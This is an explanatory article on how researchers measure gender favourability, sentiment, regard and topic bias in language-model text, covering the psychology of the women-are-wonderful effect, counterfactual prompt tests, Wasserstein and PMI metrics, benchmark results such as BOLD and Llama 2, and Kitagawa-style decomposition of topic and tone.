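# Gender favourability and sentiment bias in text written by language models, and how they are measured and labelled

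## Favourability, sentiment and topic, and how people judge women and men

Gender favourability is how much a text, finding or decision benefits women or men. Researchers study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to write references, summarise records, compare job applicants and get advice about quarrels. Many studies report that models describe or judge women more kindly than men, while others report that similar models leave women out, show them as less active or recommend lower pay for them. These findings seem to conflict partly because of what the studies measure, since a text can describe a woman in kind words and still leave her worse off.

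### Terms

Consider the sentence "Employers call back women less often than equally qualified men." A researcher could measure at least six things in it.

| Term | What it describes | In this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive or negative the wording is, usually as a score from a program | Mildly negative |
| Topic | What the text is about | Hiring, and unequal treatment in it |
| Regard | How well the text makes its subject look | Neutral or good for the women, who are as qualified as the men; poor for the employers |
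| Stance | The position the text takes for or against a group or claim | Open: a complaint on women's behalf, or a bare report |
| Agency | How far the text shows a person as acting, leading or deciding | High for the employers, low for the women |
| Favourability | Whether women or men have the advantage, whatever the tone | The outcome favours men |

The tone is negative and the outcome favours men, but the writer may well be criticising the employers. A program that treated negative wording as hostility to women would misclassify the sentence. Positive wording can also accompany an unfavourable outcome. "She is a sweet, devoted wife who never troubles her husband about money" is almost entirely praise, but it gives the woman little agency and describes an arrangement that few people would call an advantage to her.

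Favourability is the hardest of the six to define. The callback gap harms women, but an article that documents it may help them. Labellers therefore need a rule for whether to judge the gap or the article's effect, and these rules differ.

Sentiment bias is a difference in how positive texts are when only the group they mention changes, and topic bias is a difference in what those texts are about. Researchers can mistake one for the other because topic affects sentiment scores. A text about prison usually gets a lower sentiment score than a text about a wedding, whatever its writer thinks of the people in it. If a model tends to write about prisons when the prompt mentions a man and about weddings when it mentions a woman, the men's texts will score lower on average, even if the model describes male and female prisoners in the same words.

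### Sampling and counterfactual pairs

A language model builds text from tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so an early draw can determine whether a story about a nurse turns to a hospital ward or a divorce. The same prompt therefore yields different texts on different runs.

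For this reason, one text about a woman and one about a man prove very little. Suppose a program scores sentiment from −1 to +1, and the scores of texts from a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two texts then has a standard error of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, which is much larger than a true gap of 0.1. With 200 texts for each gender, the standard error of the difference between the two averages falls to 0.3 × √(2/200), or 0.03, which is small enough to detect that gap.

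Even a model's simple verdicts can vary from run to run. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had four models decide who was at fault in personal conflicts from an online forum. To check consistency, they asked the models to judge 150 of the conflicts five times each. Average agreement with the majority verdict ranged from about 90 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 99 per cent for Llama-70B.

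Researchers isolate the effect of gender by using a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for the gender of a person in them. "Maria manages nine people and has asked for a rise" and "Mario manages nine people and has asked for a rise" form such a pair. If the outputs differ consistently over many runs, the gender cue is the only part of the input that can explain the difference.

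Swapping genders is harder in real texts. Sharma and colleagues needed four versions of every conflict, because both the narrator and the other person have a gender and either might affect the verdict. They had GPT-4o rewrite the texts, changing only pronouns, gendered nouns and words for relatives. They checked fifty rewrites by hand and found that 92 per cent showed the narrator's intended gender and all showed the other person's. A swap can also change more than gender, since turning a man's girlfriend into a boyfriend makes the couple same-sex, and a model may respond to that as well.

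### The women-are-wonderful effect

The phrase in that paper's title comes from social psychology, where it names the finding that people tend to view women more favourably than men. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic tested whether a society that disadvantaged women must also think badly of them, which had seemed to follow from psychologists' long-standing view of prejudice as antipathy. For *Gender Stereotypes and Attitudes Toward Women and Men* (1989), they gave questionnaires about both sexes to 203 psychology students at Purdue University in the United States. The students had a more favourable attitude to women than to men, and their stereotype of women was also more favourable.

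In a second study, published with Stacey Otto in 1991, Eagly and Mladinic separately measured 324 Purdue students' attitudes, beliefs and emotions towards women and men. The students' attitudes and beliefs were more favourable to women, but their emotions were not. In a 1994 review, *Are People Prejudiced Against Women?*, Eagly and Mladinic questioned the assumption of a general prejudice against women. The tendency to attach more positive traits to women in general than to men became known as the women-are-wonderful effect.

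They attributed this to people associating women with nurturing. Nearly everyone rates kindness, gentleness and helpfulness as good, so a group that people link with these traits gets a high total. Eagly and Steffen had offered a reason for the link in 1984. They divided beliefs about the sexes into communal qualities, which concern care for others, and agentic qualities, which concern assertion and independence, and traced both to the different social roles that women and men occupy. People who mostly see women looking after others conclude that women are caring by nature.

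In 2004, Laurie Rudman and Stephanie Goodwin tested for the same preference indirectly, by measuring how fast people sorted pleasant and unpleasant words together with each sex. Women showed a far stronger automatic preference for their own sex than men did for theirs.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. A student who rates "women" highly as a category may not view a particular female engineer as favourably. Kristin Anderson has argued that the effect applies to women who follow traditional roles, such as raising children at home. Rudman and Peter Glick disagree, citing studies in which it also appeared for women in untraditional roles. But *Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 paper, also describes a widespread hostile stereotype of women, especially successful women, as manipulative, vindictive and self-serving.

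### Warmth, competence and benevolent sexism

If people think so well of women, women's lower standing in pay and power needs explaining. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues gave an influential answer in 2002 in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. They argued that when people meet another person or group, they want to know whether the other means well (warmth) and whether the other can act on those intentions (competence). A group can do well on one and badly on the other. In their account, people infer competence from a group's status and see a group as cold when it competes with them.

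Each combination of warmth and competence goes with a characteristic emotion. People admire groups they see as both warm and competent, and feel contempt for groups they see as neither. They envy groups they see as competent but cold, and pity groups they see as warm but incompetent. In the studies, nine samples of raters judged a range of groups, and many of the stereotypes were mixed, with a group rated high on one trait and low on the other.

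Stereotypes of women fall into both mixed categories. Housewives, like elderly people, are seen as warm but not competent, while career women and feminists are seen as competent but not warm. Fiske and colleagues suggested that people who rate women in general have the traditional homemaker in mind. That would explain both the women-are-wonderful effect and why the high ratings rest mainly on communal traits. On this view, the praise does not offset the disrespect, because it encourages women to go along with a lower position while the low rating for competence makes that position look deserved.

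Peter Glick and Susan Fiske had already built a questionnaire around this combination in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996). It distinguishes hostile sexism, an open antipathy towards women, from benevolent sexism, a set of warm, protective attitudes that treat women as dependent or less capable. One hostile item concerns women who seek power by getting control over men, and one benevolent item is that men should protect women. In six studies with 2,250 respondents, people who scored higher on benevolent sexism also tended to score higher on hostile sexism. Among men who were not students, benevolent scores were associated with positive stereotypes of women, so their goodwill was at least partly sincere.

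This goodwill towards women is conditional. *An ambivalent alliance* (Glick and Fiske, 2001), which reported on more than 15,000 people in 19 nations, describes benevolent sexism as offering protection and affection to women who accept conventional roles, while hostile sexism targets women whom people see as taking men's power. *A systematic review of the ambivalent sexism literature* (2023) similarly concludes that hostile sexism protects men's power and benevolent sexism protects traditional roles. A larger survey, part of Anglia Ruskin University's *Towards Gender Harmony* project, tested the theory in 62 nations. Magdalena Zawisza and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the theory's main principles held and that more sexist nations showed greater social dysfunction.

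Surveys of this kind cannot show that warm attitudes help keep women's status low, since something else, such as a traditional division of work, might cause both. Experiments give some support for a causal link. In three experiments with a total of 484 participants, women who had just read communal stereotypes or benevolent statements from the Inventory expressed more support for the existing order than women in the control groups.

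Koenig and colleagues (2011), in *Are leader stereotypes masculine?*, accept that the cultural stereotype of women is more positive than that of men, but point out that women still often face discrimination at work. They cite a survey of 705 women at vice-president level or above in large American companies, in which 72 per cent agreed that stereotypes about women's roles and abilities were a barrier to the highest posts. The survey measured what the women thought held them back, so it is weaker evidence than a test of employers' decisions would be. Benevolent sexism is also difficult to detect when scoring text, because a benevolently sexist sentence contains mostly approving words and a sentiment program will count it in women's favour.

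### Differences between countries, ages and decades

The size of the women-are-wonderful effect varies a good deal. In *Catching up with wonderful women*, Krys, Capaldi and colleagues (2018) analysed ratings of photographs by 4,519 students in 44 cultures. Each student saw four men and four women, some of them smiling, with no information about them, and rated each face from 1 to 7 on eight words such as "intelligent", "stupid", "honest" and "false". The students read in the instructions that people can judge others quite accurately by their looks, but the instructions did not mention gender. Averaging the eight ratings, with the scores for negative words reversed, gave a general impression of each face.

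Women scored 4.69 and men 4.59, a small gap of 0.16 standard deviations. Krys and colleagues compared the gap with an index of gender equality that they had built from six international measures, and found that the gap tended to be smaller in more equal societies (a correlation of −0.50).

| Societies | Average rating of men | Average rating of women | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
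| Ten least equal | 4.41 | 4.60 | 0.32 |
| Ten most equal | 4.74 | 4.78 | 0.05 |

The gap narrowed mostly because ratings of men rose clearly with equality (a correlation of 0.54), while the rise for women (0.25) was too weak to rule out chance. Krys and colleagues therefore suggested that "men-are-minimized" might be a better name for the effect in unequal societies. However, the difference between the two correlations was only borderline significant, and the raters were all students looking at neutral or smiling strangers. The study also averaged ratings of honesty and intelligence into one number, so it is impossible to tell whether women were rated higher on warmth, on competence or on both. In language models too, a gap in women's favour can come from high scores for women or from low scores for men, and the size of the gap is not enough to tell which.

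*New research reveals aging shifts gender stereotypes in unexpected ways* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a large meta-analysis which found that people view young and middle-aged women more favourably than men of the same age, but view older women and older men equally favourably. A test that uses only young adults could therefore overstate how general the preference for women is.

The stereotype has also changed since the theory of warmth and competence was developed. *Gender stereotypes have changed*, a 2020 study by Eagly and colleagues, combined 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, covering 30,093 adults. Respondents said whether a trait was truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Women's lead on communal traits such as affection grew over the period. Belief that the sexes are equally competent also grew, and in recent samples respondents who saw a difference more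 often rated women as more competent, according to the account of the study by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Men's lead on agentic traits such as ambition and courage did not change.

These polls don't fit the older picture of women as warm but incompetent, at least in the United States. Fiske and colleagues treated agency and competence as nearly the same thing, but the polls show different results for each. Americans now credit women with intelligence and creativity but still see men as more ambitious. Eagly again attributes this to work. Women's growing education and employment raised their reputation for competence, but women still cluster in occupations that reward social skills, so people continue to infer that women are more caring and men more assertive.

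## Text written from gendered prompts and scored for sentiment

Researchers can test whether a model writes more positively about one gender by building counterfactual pairs of sentence openings and scoring the tone of what the model writes next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues worked out this design in detail in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019), using two small models, one trained on news articles and the other on Wikipedia. The steps are the same for a model of any size.

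### From a template to two sets of scores

The test begins with templates, which are sentence openings with a gap, such as "___ started a new job and". Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for names and filled the gap with 17 common female and 17 common male names. Using many names is a precaution, since a single name also hints at age and ethnicity. They ran parallel tests with occupations and countries in place of names.

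For each completed opening, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations from the model. A sentiment program then scored each one from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), producing one set of scores for women and another for men.

The choice of sentiment-scoring program can affect the result, so Huang and colleagues used three. One was a commercial service from Google, and another was a classifier built on BERT, an early Google language model. The third counted words from a list of positive and negative opinion words and divided the positive count by the total. This word counter was right 69.6 per cent of the time on a standard test, against 92.7 per cent for the BERT classifier, but it had no learned associations with names and so was less likely to favour a gender itself. On 100 sentences that people also rated, the correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for the Google service, 0.79 for the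 BERT classifier and 0.67 for the word counter.

### The distance between two distributions

A researcher could compare the two sets by choosing a threshold, calling every text above it positive, and subtracting one group's share of positive texts from the other's. The answer would then depend on the threshold. Huang and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging the gap over every threshold from 0 to 1:

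W₁ = average over all τ of | P(women's score > τ) − P(men's score > τ) |

Here τ is the threshold, P is the share of texts that score above it, and the vertical bars give the size of the gap without its sign. This quantity is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

Suppose a model writes two texts about women, which score 0.6 and 0.8, and two about men, which score 0.5 and 0.7.

| Threshold | Women's texts above it | Men's texts above it | Gap |
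|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap is 0.5 over two stretches that are each 0.1 wide, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the men had scored 0.6 and 0.8 and the women 0.5 and 0.7, the two middle columns would swap, but the gaps and the distance would stay the same. The distance therefore shows how far apart the two groups' scores are, but not which group gets the more positive text.

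If the gaps keep their signs, their average equals the women's mean score minus the men's, which shows which group scored higher. In the example, it is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. But the difference in means can miss differences that the distance detects, and a study then needs both numbers. If the women's texts scored 0.2 and 0.8 and both men's texts scored 0.5, the means would be identical, but the distance would be 0.3 because the women's scores are more spread out.

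Huang and colleagues built two summary scores from the distance, and lower is better for both. The individual fairness score is the average distance between versions of the same template, taken over all templates. For the group fairness score, they pooled the texts from all templates, measured the distance between each group's scores and those of all groups combined, and averaged the results. In the example above, the scores for women and for men are each 0.05 from the combined set, so the group fairness score is 0.05.

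The group score can be near zero even when the individual score is high. This can happen when a model writes more positively about women after one template and more positively about men after another, because the differences can cancel out when the texts are pooled.

Chance also pushes the distance up, because the distance can never fall below zero. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance between two samples of 1,000 texts from the same source will average about 0.014, and between two samples of 50 it will average about 0.06. A small distance means little until the researcher has measured how much the model's texts vary when the prompt stays the same.

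A distance of zero is not always desirable, since a model can reach it by ignoring the word that fills the gap in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues trained their news model to treat different occupations alike, the share of continuations that stayed close in meaning to the prompt fell from 17.9 to 5.9 per cent under the strictest version of one method.

### Tone and regard

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) questioned whether tone was the right thing to score. Two sentiment programs they tested rated the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, although most people would think less of XYZ after reading it. They therefore introduced regard as a separate rating. A sentence saying that a man known for his kindness died alone has a sad tone but shows high regard for him.

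To measure regard, Sheng and colleagues wrote ten templates, five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five about work, such as "XYZ had a job as". They replaced "XYZ" with phrases for gender, such as "The woman" and "The man", or for race or sexual orientation, and had language models complete the sentences. Three coders then rated 360 of the completions for both sentiment and regard. The coders saw "XYZ" instead of these phrases, so their own views of women or men could not affect the ratings.

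The coders' sentiment and regard ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for text written from respect templates. The correlation was 0.70 for work templates, because sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words even when the job carries a stigma. For work templates, the regard ratings had a correlation of only 0.54 with scores from VADER, a sentiment program that combines a dictionary of rated words with rules about context.

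Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the coders' regard ratings and applied it to text from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with 500 completions for each combination of group and template type. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about women after work templates, where "prostitute" was a frequent completion, and more negatively about men after respect templates. The paper's title and best-known examples come from the work templates, so it is easy to forget the result about men.

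Two years later, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), by a team mostly at Amazon, tested a much larger set of prompts. It used 23,679 sentence openings of six to nine words from English Wikipedia, including 3,204 for comparing women and men. The gender prompts came only from pages about actors and actresses, so that differences between professions would not distort the comparison. They are not counterfactual pairs, so prompts such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who" and "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye" differ in much more than gender.

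Dhamala and colleagues had BERT, GPT-2 and three versions of CTRL complete the openings, and scored the results alongside the original Wikipedia sentences. Across all these texts, VADER rated those about women slightly more favourably. It labelled 4.7 per cent of them as negative, against 6.9 per cent of those about men. It labelled 17.8 per cent of the texts about women and 17.0 per cent of those about men as positive, a difference small enough to be chance.

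They also applied the regard classifier from Sheng and colleagues to the same material. The last column below shows the share of texts with positive regard minus the share with negative regard.

| Source of the text | Positive regard, men / women | Negative regard, men / women | Balance, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 37.8% / 31.1% | 7.4% / 5.8% | 30.4 / 25.3 |
| BERT | 23.7% / 22.2% | 3.5% / 2.8% | 20.2 / 19.4 |
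| GPT-2 | 21.8% / 18.6% | 27.9% / 33.0% | −6.1 / −14.4 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 35.9% / 29.3% | 7.3% / 5.4% | 28.6 / 23.9 |
| CTRL, opinion style | 26.5% / 16.2% | 10.8% / 8.5% | 15.7 / 7.7 |
| CTRL, casual thoughts | 35.1% / 27.6% | 8.8% / 6.7% | 26.3 / 20.9 |

GPT-2 was the only source with more negative regard for women than for men. In the others, women got less negative regard but also less positive regard. Net regard was higher for men in every source, including the human-written text. The same material favours women slightly on sentiment and men on regard. The regard figures need some caution because Sheng and colleagues trained their classifier on only 212 short completions, none from film biographies.

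### Nineteen models on the same prompts

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) used BOLD to prompt 19 models and VADER to score the sentiment of their text from −1 to +1. In all 19, text about actresses had a higher average score than text about actors. The average gap was about 0.14 for the 12 models without post-training and about 0.06 for the seven with it. ChatGPT, one of those seven, averaged 0.65 for actresses and 0.55 for actors.

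| Llama 2 model | Before post-training, actors / actresses | After post-training, actors / actresses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.29 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| 13 billion | 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| 34 billion | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 |
| 70 billion | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

Post-training raised the scores for both sexes in all four sizes of Llama 2, and the gap narrowed because the scores for actors rose more. In the largest model, scores rose by 0.16 for actors and 0.05 for actresses.

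Agreement among the 19 models is weaker evidence than it appears because they all completed the same openings about the same actors and actresses. Any difference between those two groups of people, or in how Wikipedia's editors wrote about them, would shift every model's scores in the same direction. Meta's researchers also scored each opening together with its continuation, so a word such as "acclaimed" in the opening would raise the score regardless of what the model wrote. BOLD's design guards against differences in the source material by scoring the original Wikipedia sentences as a baseline, but the *Llama 2* results do not include one. The results show that models wrote positively about actresses when they continued these sentences, but not how much of the gap came from the models.

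The same report also gives less favourable results from ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 minority groups meant to reveal how readily a model produces hateful text. Before post-training, women were among the three groups that drew the most toxic continuations in only three of the 12 models. The largest Llama 2 model, one of those three, wrote toxic text in 31 per cent of cases when the prompt concerned women. After post-training, the figure was 0.16 per cent. ToxiGen has no prompts about men, so the results cannot show whether women fared worse than men. They do show that a model can write positively about actresses and still produce a lot of toxic text about women when given prompts likely to elicit it.

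### Scores for distinctive words

Some researchers score the words that distinguish texts about women from texts about men, rather than the texts themselves. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) did this for about 250,000 politicians in seven languages. The researchers placed a blank beside each politician's name for BERT and similar models to fill, and kept the adjectives and verbs that each model ranked most likely.

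They then measured how closely each word was tied to a gender by comparing how often it occurred with that gender and how often it occurred overall:

PMI(word, gender) = log [ P(word | gender) / P(word) ]

The result, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when a word appears more often with a gender than it does in general. "Blonde" had a value of 1.7 for women and −2.2 for men. A second statistical model also considered whether dictionaries listed each word as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used it to find the 100 adjectives most strongly tied to each gender, then counted the positive and negative ones.

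The direction of the gap depended on the language. In English, the words for female politicians were more positive than those for male politicians. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, the words for male politicians were more positive, although one passage of the paper groups French with English. Russian words for women were more often positive and also more often negative, and Chinese showed no clear pattern. For one multilingual model, the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent of the distinctive English adjectives for men were negative, compared with 30 per cent of those for women. In Arabic, they estimated that about 40 per cent of the men's adjectives were positive, compared with 35 per cent of the women's. A result from English prompts therefore may not hold in other languages, even for the same model.

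The words behind the English result also make it look less favourable to women. Among the most distinctive positive adjectives for female politicians were "beautiful", "lovely", "sweet" and "pregnant", while those for men included "bold", "renowned" and "independent". Calling a politician lovely raises the sentiment score without saying anything about her work. The list of negative adjectives for men oddly includes "American", "first" and "great". Stańczak and colleagues explain that few words were strongly associated with men, so neutral words ended up in the list. They attribute the English gap partly to a few very positive words for women, such as "beloved".

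As with BOLD, the names belong to real people, so a model may link a word to a politician because of what journalists have written about that person, and gender may have little to do with it. The sentiment dictionaries for the seven languages also varied in quality, which may explain some of the differences between languages.

Yuanning Huang's *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar method on a smaller scale, with complete teacher evaluations. Huang had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short evaluations of "Mary Woods" and "John Woods" from a student's perspective, with prompts that gave the instructor's name, gender and subject. GPT-4 wrote 30 evaluations of each instructor in each of six subjects, for a total of 360.

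Huang extracted the adjectives and calculated an odds ratio for each, dividing its odds of appearing in the men's evaluations by its odds of appearing in the women's. A ratio above 1 meant the word was more likely to appear in the men's evaluations. Huang dropped very rare words and those with extreme ratios, then took the ten adjectives most strongly associated with each gender in each subject. Huang used TextBlob, a program that scores text from a dictionary of rated words, to give each list an average sentiment score between −1 and +1.

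| Subject | Men's ten adjectives | Women's ten adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.130 | 0.260 |
| Psychology | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Computer science | 0.129 | 0.228 |
| Education | 0.053 | 0.130 |
| Economics | 0.218 | 0.263 |
| Foreign languages | 0.202 | 0.188 |

Women's lists scored higher in five of the six subjects, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Engineering had the largest gap, with the women's score twice the men's.

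The score covers only ten words, which Huang chose because they differed between the sexes, so it does not show that GPT-4 writes twice as positively about female engineering lecturers. If every evaluation praised its subject as "knowledgeable" and "clear", neither word would appear on either list, and two almost identical sets of evaluations could still produce different scores. The lists also ignore frequency, so a word that appears three times counts as much as one that appears thirty times.

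The program also cannot identify what an adjective describes. The men's engineering list contains "many", "same", "online" and "tangible", which are hardly judgements of a teacher. Such words can pull an average towards zero even when the text is not cold towards men. In the computer science list for men, "difficult" could refer to the course material. Huang read the engineering sentences that used "admirable" or "available" and found that "available" usually praised an instructor for being approachable. One sentence about a woman used it to complain that her materials could have been available earlier. That was the only negative sentence among the 23 Huang checked, which is too little evidence to support the paper's suggestion that women receive more negative reviews.

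The lists are better evidence about stereotypes than about overall favourability. "Available" described women's approachability 12 times and men's twice. "Admirable" appeared once for women and six times for men, where it described their intellect and commitment as well as their teaching. To find out whether GPT-4 wrote more positively about women overall, a researcher would have to score the full text of all 360 evaluations and compare the averages.

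### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 swap the gender in prompts to current models and report which gender gets the more positive open-ended text. BOLD is still in use, although a survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), points out that it covers only English and relies heavily on Wikipedia. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) applies BOLD to medical models and compares their shares of positive and negative text with those in the original Wikipedia sentences. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) scores completions about women and men for sentiment and regard to test a training method that protects the privacy of the people in the data.

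Researchers have also changed what counts as a good result. *MASCRDM* (2026), which presents a system for checking models during training, treats the sentiment score nearest zero as the best for every group. This standard rewards emotionally neutral writing rather than equal treatment. A model that scored 0.40 for both women and men would do worse than one that scored 0.05 for women and −0.05 for men, although only the second treats the two groups differently.

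The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) includes somewhat newer models. One component measures how well a model keeps its sentiment neutral when the gendered wording changes. Claude 4 scored 0.83, while older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna scored 0.67. This suggests that newer models vary their tone less, but the score, like the Wasserstein distance, does not show which gender any remaining difference favours.

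*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reversed the usual design by fixing the sentiment and observing the gender. It put positive, neutral or negative traits into story prompts and measured how each changed the models' usual lean towards men. Negative traits associated with women reduced the lean by 0.32 on the study's scale, and negative traits associated with men increased it by 0.25. Neutral traits associated with women reduced it by 0.45, and those associated with men increased it by 0.10. The paper connects its findings to the women-are-wonderful effect, but these figures mainly show models matching traits to the sex people associate with them, whether or not the traits are flattering.

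Emotion labels can reveal differences that a single sentiment score would miss. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examined climate messages that models wrote for female and male audiences. On the theme of future generations, Llama 3.3 expressed more joy, admiration and caring in the messages for women, but also more sadness. A program that subtracts negative words from positive ones might find little difference between the two sets, because the additional positive and negative words could cancel out. GPT-4o expressed more approval to men and more gratitude to women. These texts address women and men instead of describing them, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models portray each sex.

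Other recent experiments use current models but measure something other than tone. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) swapped gender cues in student essays and measured how far the feedback from GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models changed. It also had the models comment on unchanged essays a second time, as a baseline for chance variation. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the kinds of persuasion in messages written by GPT-5 differed more between male and female versions of a prompt than in those written by the older GPT-4.1. This suggests that gender differences do not always shrink as models improve.

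The agency in a model's text may depend heavily on the prompt. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote 400 essays from biographies of men and 400 from biographies of women. With a neutral prompt, the agency scores were 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women, a difference that could easily be chance. With a gender-biased prompt, the men's score rose only slightly, to 0.631, while the women's fell to 0.288.

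## Separating what a text is about from how positive it is

The sentiment gaps reported so far are averages over whole sets of texts, so part of each gap may come from topic, as in the earlier example of prisons and weddings. To find out how much, a researcher has to sort the texts by topic and compare scores within each topic.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

The figures in this example are invented. A model writes texts about women and men, and each text is about either career or family.

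| | Career texts | Their average sentiment | Family texts | Their average sentiment | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 0.34 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Men | 70% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The overall average for each gender weights each topic's score by that topic's share of the texts. This gives 0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.48 for women and 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.36 for men. The overall gap is 0.12, but women score only 0.04 higher than men in texts about the same topic.

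Demographers have long faced the same problem. One town can have a higher death rate than another simply because its people are older. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into a part that comes from the make-up of the two populations and a part that comes from different rates within each age group. With topics in place of age groups, the formula is:

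gap = Σ (p − q) × (s + r)/2 + Σ (s − r) × (p + q)/2

For each topic, p is its share of the women's texts and s is the average sentiment of those texts, while q and r are the same figures for men. Σ means a sum over all topics. The left-hand sum is the part due to topic, and the right-hand sum is the part due to sentiment within topics.

- Topic: (0.3 − 0.7) × 0.32 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.52 = −0.128 + 0.208 = 0.08
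- Sentiment within topics: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.04

Two thirds of the gap therefore comes from what the texts are about.

The topic part and the sentiment part can also have opposite signs. Suppose the women's texts scored 0.28 on career and 0.48 on family, slightly below the men's on both. The women's texts would still have the higher overall average, 0.42 against 0.36, because the topic part would remain 0.08 and the sentiment part would be only −0.02. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the model favoured women in tone, even though it wrote less positively about them on both topics.

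The split depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. Suppose the career texts are about either promotions, which score 0.50 for both sexes, or redundancies, which score 0.10 for both. If 60 per cent of the women's career texts and 50 per cent of the men's are about promotions, the career averages are 0.34 for women and 0.30 for men. Treating promotions and redundancies as separate topics moves the whole gap within career into the topic effect. Very narrow topics can account for almost any difference in tone, so researchers need to fix their categories before they look at the scores.

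The choice of weights also matters when the sentiment gap differs between topics. If women scored 0.04 higher than men on family and the same on career, the sentiment part would be 0.028 using the women's topic shares as weights and 0.012 using the men's. Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two shares, which gives 0.02.

The topic part is still a bias. In an experiment with counterfactual pairs, the gender cue led the model to write about families, so the whole gap of 0.12 is an effect of gender, and the decomposition shows how that effect comes about. The 0.12 measures how much more cheerful the texts about women will be for readers overall, while the 0.04 measures how much more kindly the model describes a woman than a man in the same situation.

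### Topics in generated dialogues

A simple prompt can show how much topics can vary with gender. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's models to write two lines of dialogue between two speakers, such as "a woman and a man". They used all four gender pairings in six languages. Two graduate students drew up a list of topics, and five others scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on each topic. The topic with the highest total became the dialogue's label.

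These are the results for GPT-4 in English, with the person who speaks first named first.

| Topic | Woman to woman | Woman to man | Man to woman | Man to man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and small talk | 30% | 34% | 64% | 16% |
| Appearance | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hobbies | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Career and personal development | 42% | 6% | 10% | 56% |
| Complaints and conflict | 0% | 38% | 6% | 6% |
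| Affection and goodwill | 0% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Family and housework | 4% | 20% | 2% | 6% |

In all six languages, conversations between two men were about careers more often than conversations between two women. The gap was widest in Chinese, at 58 per cent for men and 22 per cent for women. But in English, the sex of the individual speakers mattered less than whether the pair was mixed. Careers were the most common topic for both two men and two women, but almost never came up between a woman and a man. GPT-4 seems to have written many mixed pairs as couples. In one of the paper's examples, the woman says "I can't believe you forgot my birthday again" and the man apologises.

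The differences between languages were large. Dialogues between two women discussed appearance 46 per cent of the time in Chinese, 52 per cent in Japanese and 40 per cent in Korean, but no more than 8 per cent in English, French or Spanish. In Chinese, half of the dialogues that a woman opened with a man were complaints, while 80 per cent of those that a man opened with a woman expressed affection. All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they are based on 50 dialogues per pairing, not the 100 the paper describes. Gaps of a few points could therefore be due to chance, but the largest could not.

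Ding and colleagues describe this as a test of sentiment because they treat complaints as negative and affection as positive. They did not score the wording of the dialogues, so they measured topic bias. Its effect on a sentiment score would not always favour women. Dialogues that a woman opens with a man contain far more complaints than those that a man opens with a woman, and would probably score lower for that reason alone. A low score also would not show whom the text favours. The woman with the forgotten birthday fits a stereotype of the nagging wife, but the man is at fault.

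The decomposition can compare tone within a topic only when there are texts on that topic from both groups. GPT-4 wrote no Japanese dialogues about appearance for two men, so there are none to compare with the 52 per cent for two women, and the formula has no value for the men's sentiment.

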